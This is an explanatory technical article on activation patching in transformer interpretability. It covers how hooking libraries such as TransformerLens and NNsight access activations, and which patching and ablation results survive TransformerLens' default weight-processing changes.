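# How hooking libraries change activation-patching results

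## Activation patching and the software that performs it

Activation patching is a technique for finding which parts of a trained neural network produce a given behaviour. A researcher runs the network on two inputs, copies an internal value (an activation) from one run into the other, and measures how much the output changes. The technique is part of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to identify the algorithms that trained models run. It and its variants are also called causal tracing, interchange intervention and resample ablation.

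A software library does the copying. It loads the model, names locations inside it, and overwrites values there while the model runs. Two libraries can load the same published model, run experiments that a paper would describe in the same words, and return different results. Understanding how this happens requires some knowledge of what the model does internally and how a library accesses it.

### The model as a running sum

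The models in question are transformers. A transformer splits its input text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 model from OpenAI that interpretability researchers use constantly because it is small and open, each vector has 768 entries. These vectors are the starting value of the residual stream, the running sum that every later layer reads from and adds to. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, write the stream at layer $i$ as $x_i$ and the work of an attention layer as the update

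$$x_i \;\rightarrow\; x_i + \sum_j h_{i,j}(x_i),$$

where $h_{i,j}$ is the output of attention head $j$ in that layer. A head moves information from one token position to another. After the attention layer comes an MLP layer (multi-layer perceptron), which works on each position separately and adds its own output to the stream. GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 heads in each. At the end a normalisation step, LayerNorm, rescales the final vector, and a matrix, the unembedding, converts it into logits: one score for every token in the vocabulary, from which the probabilities of the next token follow.

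Each component only adds to the residual stream, so the final vector is the sum of the starting vector and everything the heads and MLPs added. Any linear function of that vector therefore splits exactly into one contribution per component, and TransformerLens' *Exploratory Analysis Demo* uses this property to begin its analysis of GPT-2 small. A patch can overwrite the whole stream at one layer and position, or only what a single head or MLP adds to it. Every later component that reads from the stream then works on the altered value.

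### One patching experiment

Wang and colleagues studied indirect object identification, a task that has since become the standard example. The sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary", the name that occurs only once. Across 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3% of the time.

Their main measure was the logit difference, the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong one, which averaged 3.56. A single logit is a poor measure because adding the same constant to all logits leaves every probability unchanged. The constant cancels in the difference, which equals the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, so a value of 3.56 means the right name is about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret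 activation patching*, trust this measure most when measures disagree. It is unaffected by components that raise both names' logits equally, and it is close to linear in the residual stream. They also warn that a patch that merely damages the model can lower the wrong answer's logit and so look like an improvement, which is a reason to check the two logits separately.

TransformerLens' *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook* carries out a complete experiment on this task. The clean prompt opens with "After John and Mary went to the store" and breaks off after "Mary gave a bottle of milk to", with "John" as the right answer. The corrupted prompt is the same sentence with "John" as the giver, so that "Mary" becomes the right continuation. The measure stays fixed for both, as the logit of "John" minus the logit of "Mary". There are three runs:

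1. The clean run processes the clean prompt and stores the activations. Its logit difference is 4.276.
2. The corrupted run processes the corrupted prompt. Its logit difference is −2.738.
3. The patched run processes the corrupted prompt again, but at one chosen place the library overwrites the activation with the value stored in the clean run. Everything downstream then continues from the new value.

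Recovery is the share of the gap between the first two runs that the patch restores:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{patched} - \text{corrupted}}{\text{clean} - \text{corrupted}}$$

The gap here is 4.276 − (−2.738) = 7.014, so a patched run with a logit difference of 0.769 would have a recovery of 3.507 / 7.014, or 0.5. A patch with no effect scores 0, and a patch that fully restores the clean answer scores 1. Recovery can also fall outside that range. A patched logit difference of 5 would give 1.10, and one of −3.5 would give −0.11. The smaller the gap, the more a discrepancy in the patched logit difference changes recovery. A discrepancy of 0.01 changes it by about 0.001 in this experiment, but would change it by 0.1 if the gap were only 0.1.

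A single patch gives little information, so researchers usually patch many places, a practice *PatchLens* (2026) also describes. The notebook patches the residual stream at each of the 17 token positions (including a start-of-text marker that the library prepends) at the start of each of the 12 layers, for a total of 204 patched runs. In the early layers, only the position of the giver's name, the third name in the sentence, matters. The two prompts differ only there, so replacing the stream at that position before layer 0 turns the corrupted run into the clean one, and recovery must be exactly 1. Later, heads in layers 7 and 8 carry the information to the last position, where the model uses it to predict the name.

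Researchers can also patch in the other direction, inserting corrupted activations into the clean run. Heimersheim and Nanda call this noising, and call patching clean activations into the corrupted run denoising. They stress that the two are not symmetric. Suppose a component C works only if it gets correct input from both A and B. Restoring A alone in a corrupted run does not fix C, because B is still wrong, but corrupting A alone in a clean run breaks C. So denoising would miss A, while noising would find it. Two researchers using identical software can therefore disagree just because they patched in different directions.

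The way a prompt is corrupted can also change the results. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) compared swapping a name or landmark in the prompt with adding random noise to its key tokens. In a factual-recall task on GPT-2 XL, noise produced a peak effect two to five times as high as swapping did. Zhang and Nanda examined three choices: how to corrupt the prompt, what to measure, and whether to patch layers singly or in groups. The library that performs the patch is a further choice, which they did not examine.

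### Ablation

A researcher can also overwrite an activation with a constant, which requires no second prompt. Zero ablation sets the activation to zero, and mean ablation sets it to its average over a dataset. In the TransformerLens notebook, zeroing the value vectors of one head in layer 0, from which the head builds its output, raises the model's loss on a sample sentence from 3.999 to 5.453.

Wang and colleagues chose the mean because they found that zero ablation gave noisy results. They argue that zero is an arbitrary value and that later components may rely on an activation's average as if it were a constant. But the mean depends on which sentences are averaged. They used sentences with three unrelated names and no repetition. An average over the task's own sentences would have kept the information that some name occurs twice, which was part of what the ablation had to remove. They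 also averaged within each sentence template to keep the grammar at a given position constant.

In activation patching, the replacement value comes from another run of the same model in the same library, so the library's convention for storing that activation applies to both the original and the replacement. Zero ablation instead inserts a zero that does not come from a run of the model, so what that zero represents depends on the library's convention.

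### How a hook reaches an activation

Nearly all of this work happens in PyTorch, a framework that builds a network from nested units called modules. Each layer is a module, as is each matrix inside it, and every module has a forward method that takes an input and computes an output. A hook is a function that the user attaches to a module. PyTorch calls the hook each time after the forward method has computed an output, according to *torch.nn.modules.module.register_module_forward_hook*, PyTorch's reference page for the variant that attaches to all modules at once. If the hook returns a value, that value replaces the output; otherwise the output is unchanged. Patching uses one hook to store the output during the clean run and another to substitute the stored vector during the patched run. A pre-hook runs before the forward method and can change its input.

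*NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) includes a small intervention written this way. A pre-hook in layer 16 of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, sets three neurons to 10 at the last token of "The truth is the", and the model continues with "lie" instead of "truth". The intervention takes six lines in plain PyTorch, including one to attach the hook and one to remove it.

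It is easy to forget to remove a hook, which then stays on the model and alters the next run too. Plain hooks can also access only a module's inputs and outputs. Many quantities of interest, such as the weights a head gives to earlier tokens, may exist only as intermediate variables inside a forward method, where these hooks can't reach them. TransformerLens addresses this by passing each activation of interest through a hook point, a small named module that returns the activation unchanged and gives hooks a place to attach.

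### Two designs of library

Putting hook points anywhere in a model requires control of its code, and hooking libraries differ in whether they have that control. Models usually come from HuggingFace, a company whose Transformers library provides standard code for hundreds of architectures, along with trained weights to download. A hooking library can rewrite the model in its own code and copy the weights over, or it can attach to HuggingFace's code without changing it.

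Neel Nanda wrote TransformerLens after leaving the interpretability team at Anthropic, because he found plenty of good open-source infrastructure for training and running models but very little for looking inside them. Its original model class, HookedTransformer, is a reimplementation that loads more than 40 GPT-style models into one common architecture. The attention pattern of layer 0 has the same name in all of them, and the attention weights have the same shape, so analysis code written for one model runs on another. Nanda said he wanted to keep the gap between having an idea for an experiment and seeing its result as small as possible. By default, the class also rewrites the weights on loading into a form that is easier to analyse. The TransformerLens demo says these changes simplify the model's internals and preserve its output.

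The drawback is that someone has to reimplement every new architecture correctly. Dumas (2025), in *nnterp*, objects that this introduces numerical mismatches with the original and loses optimisations made for particular architectures. The maintainers of TransformerLens now largely agree. In their guide to version 3, they write that a single implementation for everything was "beautiful in theory", but that any divergence from HuggingFace's version was a latent source of bugs.

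The other design is the wrapper. NNsight, the library of Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, wraps every module of an existing PyTorch network, transformer or not, and exposes its inputs, outputs and gradients. It shortens the Llama intervention above to three lines. Its developers emphasize scale more than exactness. When the experiment is separate from the code that runs the model, a researcher can send it to a shared server that already holds a model too large for most laboratories. Pyvene, another wrapper, lets the user declare interventions in a configuration and attaches the hooks itself. This category also includes hand-written hooks on a HuggingFace model and two other libraries, *TDHook* (2025), which builds on PyTorch's own hooks, and *Interpreto* (2025), which takes its models through HuggingFace's interface and lists NNsight in its tested environment.

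This design is better for preserving a model's exact behaviour, since HuggingFace's own code does the computing. But users also have to handle HuggingFace's inconsistencies. The layers are at `model.transformer.h` in GPT-2 and at `model.model.layers` in LLaMA, and their behaviour can change between library versions. Dumas reports that from version 4.54 of the Transformers library, the layers of Llama and Qwen models returned a bare tensor instead of a tuple, which caused silent bugs in many interpretability experiments. Code that takes element 0 to unpack the tuple will, on a bare tensor, take the first prompt of the batch.

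Dumas's nnterp is meant to keep the advantages of both. It is built on NNsight and renames the modules of more than 50 model variants to one scheme, but still runs HuggingFace's code. When it loads a model, it also tests whether the outputs have the expected shapes, whether attention weights sum to 1 and whether interventions change the output at all. These tests caught the 4.54 change on its first day. Dumas calls them sanity checks and does not claim that they guarantee correctness. TransformerLens version 3 takes a similar approach with TransformerBridge, which keeps the HuggingFace model, maps its parts onto a common set of components and adds uniform hook points to them. The old names still work, and the bridge does not change the raw weights unless the user asks for the old processing.

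So the two designs have become more similar, though much published code still uses HookedTransformer, and the results from that code depend on it. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues came close to testing whether the choice of library changes patching results. They ran activation patching on 32 indirect-object sentences in three models, using NNsight, TransformerLens, pyvene and an older toolkit, baukit. On the two larger models, all four took nearly the same time, and the paper recommends choosing by usability, features and fit with existing work. However, their table gives only running times, not patching effects, so it doesn't show whether the four libraries produced the same results.

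### Three questions about agreement

Two libraries can agree in three ways. They can compute the same output from the same input, hold the same values at corresponding places inside the model, or produce the same effect from the same intervention. Most people check the first, since it only requires comparing logits. Agreement of outputs within a stated tolerance is called parity. Parity does not guarantee either of the other two kinds of agreement, and this can be shown with a model that has a single activation.

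Suppose the original model computes an activation $h$ and outputs $2h$, with $h = 3$ on the clean prompt and $h = 1$ on the corrupted one. The outputs are 6 and 2. A second library stores $h' = h - 2$ instead and corrects for the shift by outputting $2h' + 4$. Its activations are 1 and −1, and its outputs are again 6 and 2. The two programs give the same output for every input, but their stored activations always differ by 2.

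| Intervention | Original | Second library |
|---|---|---|
| Patch the clean activation into the corrupted run | 6 | 6 |
| Zero-ablate the activation in the clean run | 0 | 4 |

Patching gives a recovery of 1 in both libraries, because each takes the replacement activation from its own clean run, so the replacement includes the shift. Zero ablation gives different answers because the two libraries set different things to zero, but neither answer is a mistake. A worse problem occurs if someone saves the clean activation, 3, from the original and loads it into the corrupted run of the second library. The output is then 10 and the recovery is 2, even though the two programs would pass any comparison of their outputs.

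The second question also comes up in practice outside patching. Tuned Lens, a package that reads predictions from a model's intermediate layers, applies the final LayerNorm itself. Its tutorial therefore loads GPT-2 into TransformerLens with one default weight change turned off, the one that merges part of that LayerNorm into the unembedding. That change preserves the model's output but alters the unembedding, which Tuned Lens reuses.

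Agreement on internal values does not settle the third question either. A PyTorch forward hook receives a module's correct input along with its output, but it runs after the module has finished computing, so editing the input there cannot change the output. A pre-hook on the same module reads the same input values but runs before the computation, so the edit takes effect.

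## What TransformerLens does to the weights on loading

A researcher who loads GPT-2 small with `HookedTransformer.from_pretrained` gets a model that gives the same probabilities as the one on HuggingFace but holds different parameters. Five switches control the rewriting. According to TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.HookedTransformer*, the reference page for the class, four of them are on by default:

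- `fold_ln` merges the learned parameters of each normalisation layer into the linear layer that follows it.
- `center_writing_weights` subtracts the mean from every weight vector that writes to the residual stream.
- `center_unembed` subtracts the mean from the unembedding.
- `fold_value_biases` moves a constant out of the individual attention heads and into the bias of the whole attention layer.

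The fifth option, `refactor_factored_attn_matrices`, is experimental and off by default. Loading a model with `from_pretrained_no_processing` turns all five off. `fold_ln` and `center_writing_weights` depend on how the model normalises the residual stream, so this section explains normalisation first.

### LayerNorm and RMSNorm

In GPT-2 no component reads the residual stream directly. Every attention layer, every MLP and the unembedding has a LayerNorm in front of it, which takes the vector $x_0$ at one token position and performs four steps:

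1. Subtract the mean of the entries: $x_1 = x_0 - \text{mean}(x_0)$.
2. Divide by the standard deviation: $x_2 = x_1 / \sqrt{\text{mean}(x_1^2)}$.
3. Multiply by a gain: $x_3 = x_2 \odot w$.
4. Add a bias: $x_4 = x_3 + b$.

The means are over the entries of the vector (768 in GPT-2 small), and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. Since $x_1$ has mean zero, the square root in the second step is its standard deviation. The gain $w$ and bias $b$ are learned parameters with one number per entry. Implementations also add a tiny constant inside the square root to avoid dividing by zero, but the arguments below don't depend on it.

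Only the second step is non-linear, since doubling the input leaves $x_2$ unchanged. The other three are ordinary linear algebra, so a library can absorb them into neighbouring matrices.

Many newer models, including Llama and Gemma, use RMSNorm (root mean square normalisation) instead. It omits the first and last steps, so it divides the vector by the square root of its mean square and multiplies by a gain:

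$$\text{RMSNorm}(x_0) = \frac{x_0}{\sqrt{\text{mean}(x_0^2)}} \odot w$$

### Folding the normalisation parameters

The output of a LayerNorm goes straight into a linear layer with some matrix $W$ and bias $B$. Writing vectors as rows, so that matrices multiply from the right, the linear layer computes

$$x_4 W + B = (x_2 \odot w + b)W + B = x_2\,\text{diag}(w)\,W + (B + bW),$$

where $\text{diag}(w)$ is the matrix with the gain on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. A linear layer with the parameters

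$$W_\text{eff} = \text{diag}(w)\,W, \qquad b_\text{eff} = B + bW$$

therefore gives the same output when it receives $x_2$ as the original gave when it received $x_4$. The equality holds for every possible $x_2$, including one that no ordinary text would produce. Everything downstream gets the same numbers, so the probabilities can't change.

A four-dimensional example shows what does change. The input is (4, 2, 0, 2), the gain is (2, 1, 1, 1), and the bias is (0, 0, 1, 0). The next layer has a single output, with weights (1, 1, 1, 1) and no bias.

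| Stage | Raw weights | Folded weights |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract the mean, 2 | (2, 0, −2, 0) | (2, 0, −2, 0) |
| Divide by the standard deviation, √2 | (1.41, 0, −1.41, 0) | (1.41, 0, −1.41, 0) |
| Multiply by the gain | (2.83, 0, −1.41, 0) | no such step |
| Add the bias | (2.83, 0, −0.41, 0) | no such step |
| Weights of the next layer | (1, 1, 1, 1) | (2, 1, 1, 1) |
| Bias of the next layer | 0 | 1 |
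| Output of the next layer | 1 + √2 ≈ 2.41 | 1 + √2 ≈ 2.41 |

The two models produce equal outputs, but a hook on the normalisation layer's output reads (2.83, 0, −0.41, 0) in one and (1.41, 0, −1.41, 0) in the other.

In source code from before version 3, shown in TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/ 77%*, the library folds each layer's first LayerNorm into the query and key matrices, which determine how strongly a head attends from one position to another, and into the value matrix, which determines what the head copies. It folds the second LayerNorm into the MLP's input matrix, and also into the gate matrix in models that have one. It folds the model's final LayerNorm into the unembedding. GPT-2's unembedding has no bias, so the folding adds one, with a constant for each token in the vocabulary. Some models, such as GPT-Neo, also lack biases on their queries, keys and values.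 For these, version 3 first creates biases of zero to absorb the term $bW$, according to TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.weight_processing module*.

The same function then subtracts from each column of $W_\text{eff}$ its mean, and there is no separate option to turn this off. The output stays the same because the entries of $x_2$ sum to zero, so adding the same number to every weight in a column has no effect. In the example, the folded weights (2, 1, 1, 1) have mean 1.25 and become (0.75, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25). The output is 0.75 × 1.41 + 0.25 × 1.41 + 1, which is again 2.41. No activation changes, but anyone who studies the weights will find that they differ from the checkpoint by more than the gain.

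The library must compute the new bias before centring the weights, because the bias is calculated from the original matrix. In the example, the reverse order would give a new bias of −0.25 instead of 1, and an output of 1.16 instead of 2.41.

After folding, the library discards the gain and the bias and uses a normalisation layer, LayerNormPre, that only centres and normalises. The folded matrix alone is not enough to recover the original, because many combinations of gain and matrix have the same product. A user who wants the raw weights has to reload the model.

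### Centring what is written to the residual stream

LayerNorm first subtracts the mean, so the mean of the residual stream never reaches any component. The mean is the part of the vector that lies along the direction (1, 1, …, 1). TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/components/layer_norm_pre.py* (2026) includes a comment that equates centring with deleting this direction. GPT-2 small's residual stream therefore has 767 usable dimensions out of 768.

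`center_writing_weights` stops the model from writing there. Let $P$ be the operation that subtracts from a vector its own mean. It is linear, and applying it twice is the same as applying it once. Suppose a component computes some internal vector $z$ and writes $zW + B$ to the stream. If the library subtracts from each row of $W$ its mean, and from $B$ its mean, the component writes $(zW + B)P$ instead. When it does this for every component and for the embeddings, the stream becomes the sum of the centred contributions, which is $x_0P$ where it used to be $x_0$. The first step of the next LayerNorm gives

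$$(x_0P)P = x_0P = x_1,$$

exactly as before.

The first attention layer receives the same normalised vector as in the raw model, so it computes the same attention and writes the same vector apart from its mean. The next LayerNorm removes the mean in both models, so the first MLP also receives the same input. The same argument applies to each later layer, up to the unembedding.

In the example, the stream at this point changes from (4, 2, 0, 2) to (2, 0, −2, 0), and its length falls from 4.90 to 2.83. A plot of the residual stream's length at each layer can therefore look different in the two models, although they compute the same function. *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode*, TransformerLens' guide to running version 3 with the old processing, lists analyzing these lengths as one reason to turn the processing on.

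The library's description of this step mistakenly lists the MLP's output matrix $W_\text{out}$ twice and omits $W_O$, the output matrix of the attention heads. In versions before 3, the code centres both matrices, their biases, the token embedding and, where the model has one, the positional embedding.

### Centring the unembedding

The unembedding has one vector $u_v$ and one bias $\beta_v$ for each token $v$ in the vocabulary, and the logit of that token is $\ell_v = x \cdot u_v + \beta_v$, where $x$ is the final normalised vector. `center_unembed` subtracts the average of all these vectors, $\bar u$, from each of them, and the average bias $\bar\beta$ from each bias. The new logits are

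$$\ell'_v = \ell_v - c, \qquad c = x \cdot \bar u + \bar\beta.$$

The constant $c$ is the same for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax, which turns logits into probabilities, cancels it:

$$\frac{e^{\ell_v - c}}{\sum_k e^{\ell_k - c}} = \frac{e^{-c}\,e^{\ell_v}}{e^{-c}\sum_k e^{\ell_k}} = \frac{e^{\ell_v}}{\sum_k e^{\ell_k}}$$

With a vocabulary of three tokens and logits of 5, 3 and 1, the centred logits are 2, 0 and −2. Centring leaves the probabilities at about 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016 and the logit difference between the first two tokens at 2, but it lowers the first token's logit from 5 to 2.

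Unlike the other default changes, this one alters the model's output. Because $c$ depends on $x$, the shift varies across positions and prompts, which affects measurements of a single logit.

The library centres the unembedding in two easily confused ways. During folding, it subtracts from each token's vector the mean of that vector's 768 entries, which leaves the logits unchanged. The `center_unembed` option subtracts the mean vector over the whole vocabulary from every token's vector, which shifts the logits.

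### Folding the value biases

An attention head computes a value vector at every position and takes a weighted average of them. The value at position $s$ is $x_sW_V + b_V$, and the average for a later position $t$ uses attention weights $A_{ts}$ that sum to 1. The result, which TransformerLens calls $z$, is

$$z_t = \sum_s A_{ts}\,(x_sW_V + b_V) = \sum_s A_{ts}\,x_sW_V + b_V.$$

The value bias adds the same amount to a head's weighted average of values, whatever the head attends to. For example, if a head gives weights 0.7 and 0.3 to two positions whose values are 1 and 3 before the bias, the average is 1.6. A bias of 5 raises the values to 6 and 8 and the average to 6.6.

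The head then multiplies $z$ by its output matrix, so its value bias adds the constant $b_VW_O$ to the layer's output on every input. `fold_value_biases` adds up these constants over the heads $h$ in a layer, puts the sum into the layer's output bias, and sets the value biases to zero:

$$b_O^\text{new} = b_O + \sum_h b_V^h W_O^h, \qquad b_V^\text{new} = 0$$

The layer's total output stays the same, but each head's output loses a constant. The maintainers made this change because they consider the constant uninformative about what the head does. If LayerNorm has already been folded, $b_V$ also contains the LayerNorm's bias term, so that term moves into the output bias as well.

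The argument holds only if the attention weights sum to 1. Softmax guarantees this in an ordinary attention head, but an experimenter can change the sum by overwriting the weights, for example by setting them to zero.

### Refactoring the attention matrices

The optional fifth change is possible because a head's behaviour depends on its four matrices only through two products. Leaving biases aside, $W_QW_K^T$ determines the attention scores and $W_VW_O$ determines the head's output for a given attention pattern. Many pairs of matrices have the same product. In a head with a single internal dimension, for example, $W_V = 6$ and $W_O = 0.5$ have the same product as $W_V = 3$ and $W_O = 1$. An input of 2 gives an output of 6 in both cases, but $z$ is 12 in the first and 6 in the second.

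TransformerLens chooses one particular pair by singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as $USV^T$, where $U$ and $V$ have perpendicular columns of length 1 and $S$ is diagonal. For the values it sets

$$W_V = US, \qquad W_O = V^T,$$

so that $z$ has the same length as the vector that the head writes. For queries and keys it decomposes the other product and splits $S$ evenly, with $W_Q = U\sqrt S$ and $W_K = V\sqrt S$. The query and key biases complicate this, since the attention score also contains products of biases with inputs. The library handles them by attaching each bias to its matrix as an extra row, as if the input had one more entry that always equals 1, and decomposing the enlarged product.

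The attention weights and the layer's output stay the same, but the individual coordinates of the queries, keys, values and $z$ change, so a result about "the third coordinate of $z$" has no counterpart in the raw model. The decomposition also determines each pair of singular vectors only up to a shared sign, so two numerical routines can return coordinates with opposite signs.

### What a hook reads after the default changes

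For a model like GPT-2, with LayerNorm throughout, the derivations above imply that the four default changes together affect each activation as follows.

| Activation | Change from the raw model, in exact arithmetic |
|---|---|
| Residual stream | loses its mean |
| Output of a normalisation layer | $x_2$ instead of $x_2 \odot w + b$ |
| Queries, keys, attention weights | none |
| Values and $z$ | lose a constant vector for each head |
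| Output of one head | loses a constant vector, and its mean |
| Output of an attention layer | loses its mean |
| MLP neurons, before and after the activation function | none |
| Output of an MLP | loses its mean |
| Logits | lose a constant that is equal for all tokens at a position |
| Probabilities, logit differences | none |

### Models for which a step fails

These proofs assume LayerNorm, placed directly before each component that reads the residual stream, and a softmax applied directly to the logits. Many models violate one of these assumptions. In most such cases the library skips the processing step that depends on it and logs a warning, so the same call with the same options processes GPT-2 and Llama differently.

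RMSNorm is the most common exception. Because it doesn't subtract the mean, later components can read information from the all-ones direction. With a gain of 1, RMSNorm turns (4, 2, 0, 2) into about (1.63, 0.82, 0, 0.82), and a next layer with weights (1, 1, 1, 1) outputs 3.27. If the library had centred the stream to (2, 0, −2, 0), RMSNorm would have given about (1.41, 0, −1.41, 0) and the next layer would have output 0. Centring the reading weights would also make the output 0, because (1, 1, 1, 1) minus its mean is (0, 0, 0, 0). TransformerLens therefore skips both kinds of centring for these models and folds only the gain, which remains valid. It still centres the unembedding over the vocabulary, because the justification for that step depends only on the softmax.

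A few small, older models that Nanda trained have LayerNorm inside the layers but RMSNorm before the unembedding, which a comment in the code attributes to a "dumb bug" in the training script. The library correctly leaves their writing weights uncentred. However, when `fold_ln` is on, the folding function from before version 3 still subtracts the mean from each token's unembedding vector. This is valid only if the vector it multiplies has mean zero, which RMSNorm does not guarantee. Going by the code alone, the subtraction would change these models' probabilities unless the subtracted means are equal for all tokens.

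Gemma 2 violates the assumption about the softmax because it soft-caps its logits, replacing each logit $\ell$ with $30\tanh(\ell/30)$ so that none can exceed 30 in size. Logits of 40 and 20 become 26.1 and 17.5, a difference of 8.6. If centring first shifted them to 20 and 0, they would become 17.5 and 0, a difference of 17.5, and the probabilities would change. `from_pretrained` therefore switches `center_unembed` off when a model has a soft cap. Before version 3, the method `process_weights_`, which researchers can call on a model they have trained themselves, lacks this check and would centre the unembedding of a soft-capped model. It also always folds the value biases, with no option to turn this off.

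Rotary position embeddings, which most recent models use, rule out the refactoring. They rotate each query and key by an angle that depends on its position, so the score between positions $t$ and $s$ is

$$x_t W_Q\, R_{t-s}\, W_K^T x_s^T,$$

with a rotation $R_{t-s}$ between the two matrices. There is then no single product $W_QW_K^T$ to decompose, and a change of coordinates inside the head would generally not pass through the rotation. Here the library stops with an error instead of skipping the step. The error also blocks the refactoring of values and outputs, though rotary embeddings leave those alone and the algebra would allow it.

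TransformerLens also turns off folding and centring for some models because of where they apply normalisation. OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, normalises the output of each component instead of its input. The normalised vector is added directly to the residual stream, so no matrix follows to absorb the gain, and components read the stream without its mean removed. TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/HookedTransformer.py* (2026) includes a check that turns off both `fold_ln` and `center_writing_weights` for OLMo 2. Shortformer-style models add the positional embedding to the normalised vector just before the query and key matrices. Folding the gain into those matrices would rescale the positional embedding too, so the library turns off folding and centring. It also turns off `center_unembed`, though the softmax argument gives no reason to do so.

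For mixture-of-experts models, which route each token to a few of many parallel MLPs, the library skips folding with a warning that the weights "can't be folded". Folding is mathematically possible, but the library doesn't implement it for these models. The gain of the LayerNorm before the MLPs could be folded into the matrices of the router and every expert, and the LayerNorm before attention could be folded as usual.

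Some models also need changes before any of these steps. Gemma multiplies its token embeddings by $\sqrt{d}$ before they enter the residual stream, where $d$ is the number of entries in the stream. TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/model_bridge/architecture_adapter.py* (2026) gives this scaling as its example of a transformation that an architecture can apply to the weights before the standard processing. If HuggingFace's module already scales the embeddings and a developer scales them again, they will be too large by a factor of $\sqrt{d}$, which would change the probabilities.

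With so many cases to handle, the code can be wrong for a particular model even if the math is proven. The maintainers check for this with benchmarks, described in the `transformer_lens.benchmarks.granular_weight_processing` module, that run each processing step alone and in combination to find which ones cause problems.

### "Mathematically equivalent" and "will not match"

The TransformerLens guide to compatibility mode seems to contradict itself. Its table of switches describes `fold_ln` as "mathematically equivalent", but its table of uses advises against the processed mode for comparing logits with HuggingFace because "Folding changes weights; logits will not match HF."

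The advice is sound, but the reason is wrong if "folding" means `fold_ln`. Folding a LayerNorm changes the weights but, in exact arithmetic, not the logits. The logits change because of `center_unembed`, which compatibility mode also turns on by default. The TransformerLens source code describes this option accurately: it leaves log probabilities and loss unaffected "but does change logits". The second statement is true of the default processing as a whole, which is probably what "folding" means there.

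Rounding is the other source of mismatch. Storing the product $\text{diag}(w)W$ rounds it, so even a model with only `fold_ln` turned on will differ slightly from the original. In 16-bit formats the effect is large enough that the library recommends loading without processing.

A user can tell these apart by comparing log probabilities as well as logits. In the three-token example, HuggingFace's logits (5, 3 and 1) are each 3 higher than the processed logits (2, 0 and −2), but the log probabilities agree. Reloading with `center_unembed=False` should remove the offset and leave only rounding error. Gemma 2 should have no offset, since `from_pretrained` already turns that option off. A discrepancy that varies from token to token by more than rounding error can't come from centring the unembedding.

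## Which patching results survive weight processing

Whether a patch has the same effect with raw and processed weights depends on what the researcher inserts and where. Simple algebra is enough to determine the answer in most cases, assuming exact arithmetic as in the derivations above.

### The general rule

Take one hook point inside the model, and call the activation there $a$ with raw weights and $a'$ with processed weights. The changes described in the previous section all relate the two by

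$$a' = aT + c,$$

where the matrix $T$ and the vector $c$ depend on the weights but not on the prompt. In GPT-2's residual stream, $T$ subtracts the mean and $c$ is zero. For a head's value vectors, $T$ changes nothing and $c$ is a constant shift. The logits are an exception, because their shift varies with the prompt, and they come last in this section.

Write $F(a)$ for the next-token probabilities that the rest of the raw model computes from $a$, and $F'(a')$ for the same thing in the processed model. Since processing preserves the probabilities,

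$$F'(aT + c) = F(a).$$

$T$ may discard information, as subtracting a mean does, but only information that no later layer uses.

Suppose a researcher replaces $a$ with $b$, the activation from another run. In the processed model, that activation is $bT + c$, so the patched output is $F'(bT + c) = F(b)$. The patch therefore has the same effect in both versions, whether it goes from clean to corrupted or from corrupted to clean. This holds even though $b$ and the rest of the state come from different prompts, because the derivations don't require all the vectors in a run to come from the same text.

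Path patching results also survive weight processing. Heimersheim and Nanda describe this variant as letting a patch reach only one chosen later component, to test whether two components interact directly. That component's input changes by $b - a$ in the raw model and by $(b - a)T$ in the processed one, where $c$ cancels.

Mean ablation survives because the average of the vectors $a_iT + c$ is $\bar aT + c$, where $\bar a$ is the average of the $a_i$. The researcher has to use the same dataset for both versions and compute each version's average from its own activations. A blend of two activations, such as the point halfway between clean and corrupted, survives for the same reason.

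Zero ablation results may not survive weight processing. Setting the raw activation to zero gives $F(0) = F'(c)$, while setting the processed activation to zero gives $F'(0)$. The two agree only if $c$ is zero or has no effect on the later layers' output. Multiplying an activation by some other number has the same problem. For example, doubling the raw activation gives $2aT + c$ when translated to the processed model, while doubling the processed activation gives $2aT + 2c$.

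Adding a fixed vector $v$ to a raw activation, as in steering or noise experiments, corresponds to adding $vT$ in the processed model. Adding $v$ to the processed model instead has the same effect only when later layers don't use the difference between $v$ and $vT$. If a researcher computes a steering vector separately in each model, as the difference between two activations, the result is $v$ in the raw model and $vT$ in the processed model, so steering has the same effect in both.

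Edits to single coordinates need a stronger condition. The edited coordinate must represent the same quantity in both versions, and it doesn't if $T$ mixes the coordinates.

TransformerLens' default weight changes are mild compared with others that preserve a transformer's function. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025), a survey, lists the weight changes that preserve the function multi-head attention computes. An invertible matrix and its inverse can be inserted between a head's query and key weights, another such pair can be inserted between its value and output weights, and the heads can be reordered. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) gives a simple case, in which a head's value weights and value bias are multiplied by some factor and its output weights are divided by it. With a factor of 10, $T$ multiplies the head's $z$ by 10, and $c$ is zero. Results from copying,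 mean ablation and zero ablation of $z$ all survive, but a noise vector of fixed size has a tenth of its former effect. The optional refactoring in TransformerLens belongs to the same family of changes, and it also mixes the coordinates of $z$.

### The residual stream and whole layers

In GPT-2, centring removes the mean from the residual stream and from whatever each attention layer or MLP adds to it. Zero has mean zero, so $c = 0$, and zero-ablating the stream or the complete output of an attention layer or MLP gives the same result in both versions. Adding a given vector also gives the same result, because the next LayerNorm removes the vector's mean in either version.

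The results can differ when a researcher bases the size of the vector on a quantity measured from the model. Zhang and Nanda, for example, set the scale of their noise to three times the standard deviation of the token embeddings. If a vocabulary has two tokens with embeddings (4, 2, 0, 2) and (1, −1, 1, −1), the standard deviation over all eight numbers is 1.58. Centring changes the first embedding to (2, 0, −2, 0) and leaves the second unchanged, which lowers the standard deviation to 1.22. Tripling these values gives a noise scale of 4.74 with raw weights and 3.67 with processed ones. Using the raw model's noise scale in the processed model removes the discrepancy.

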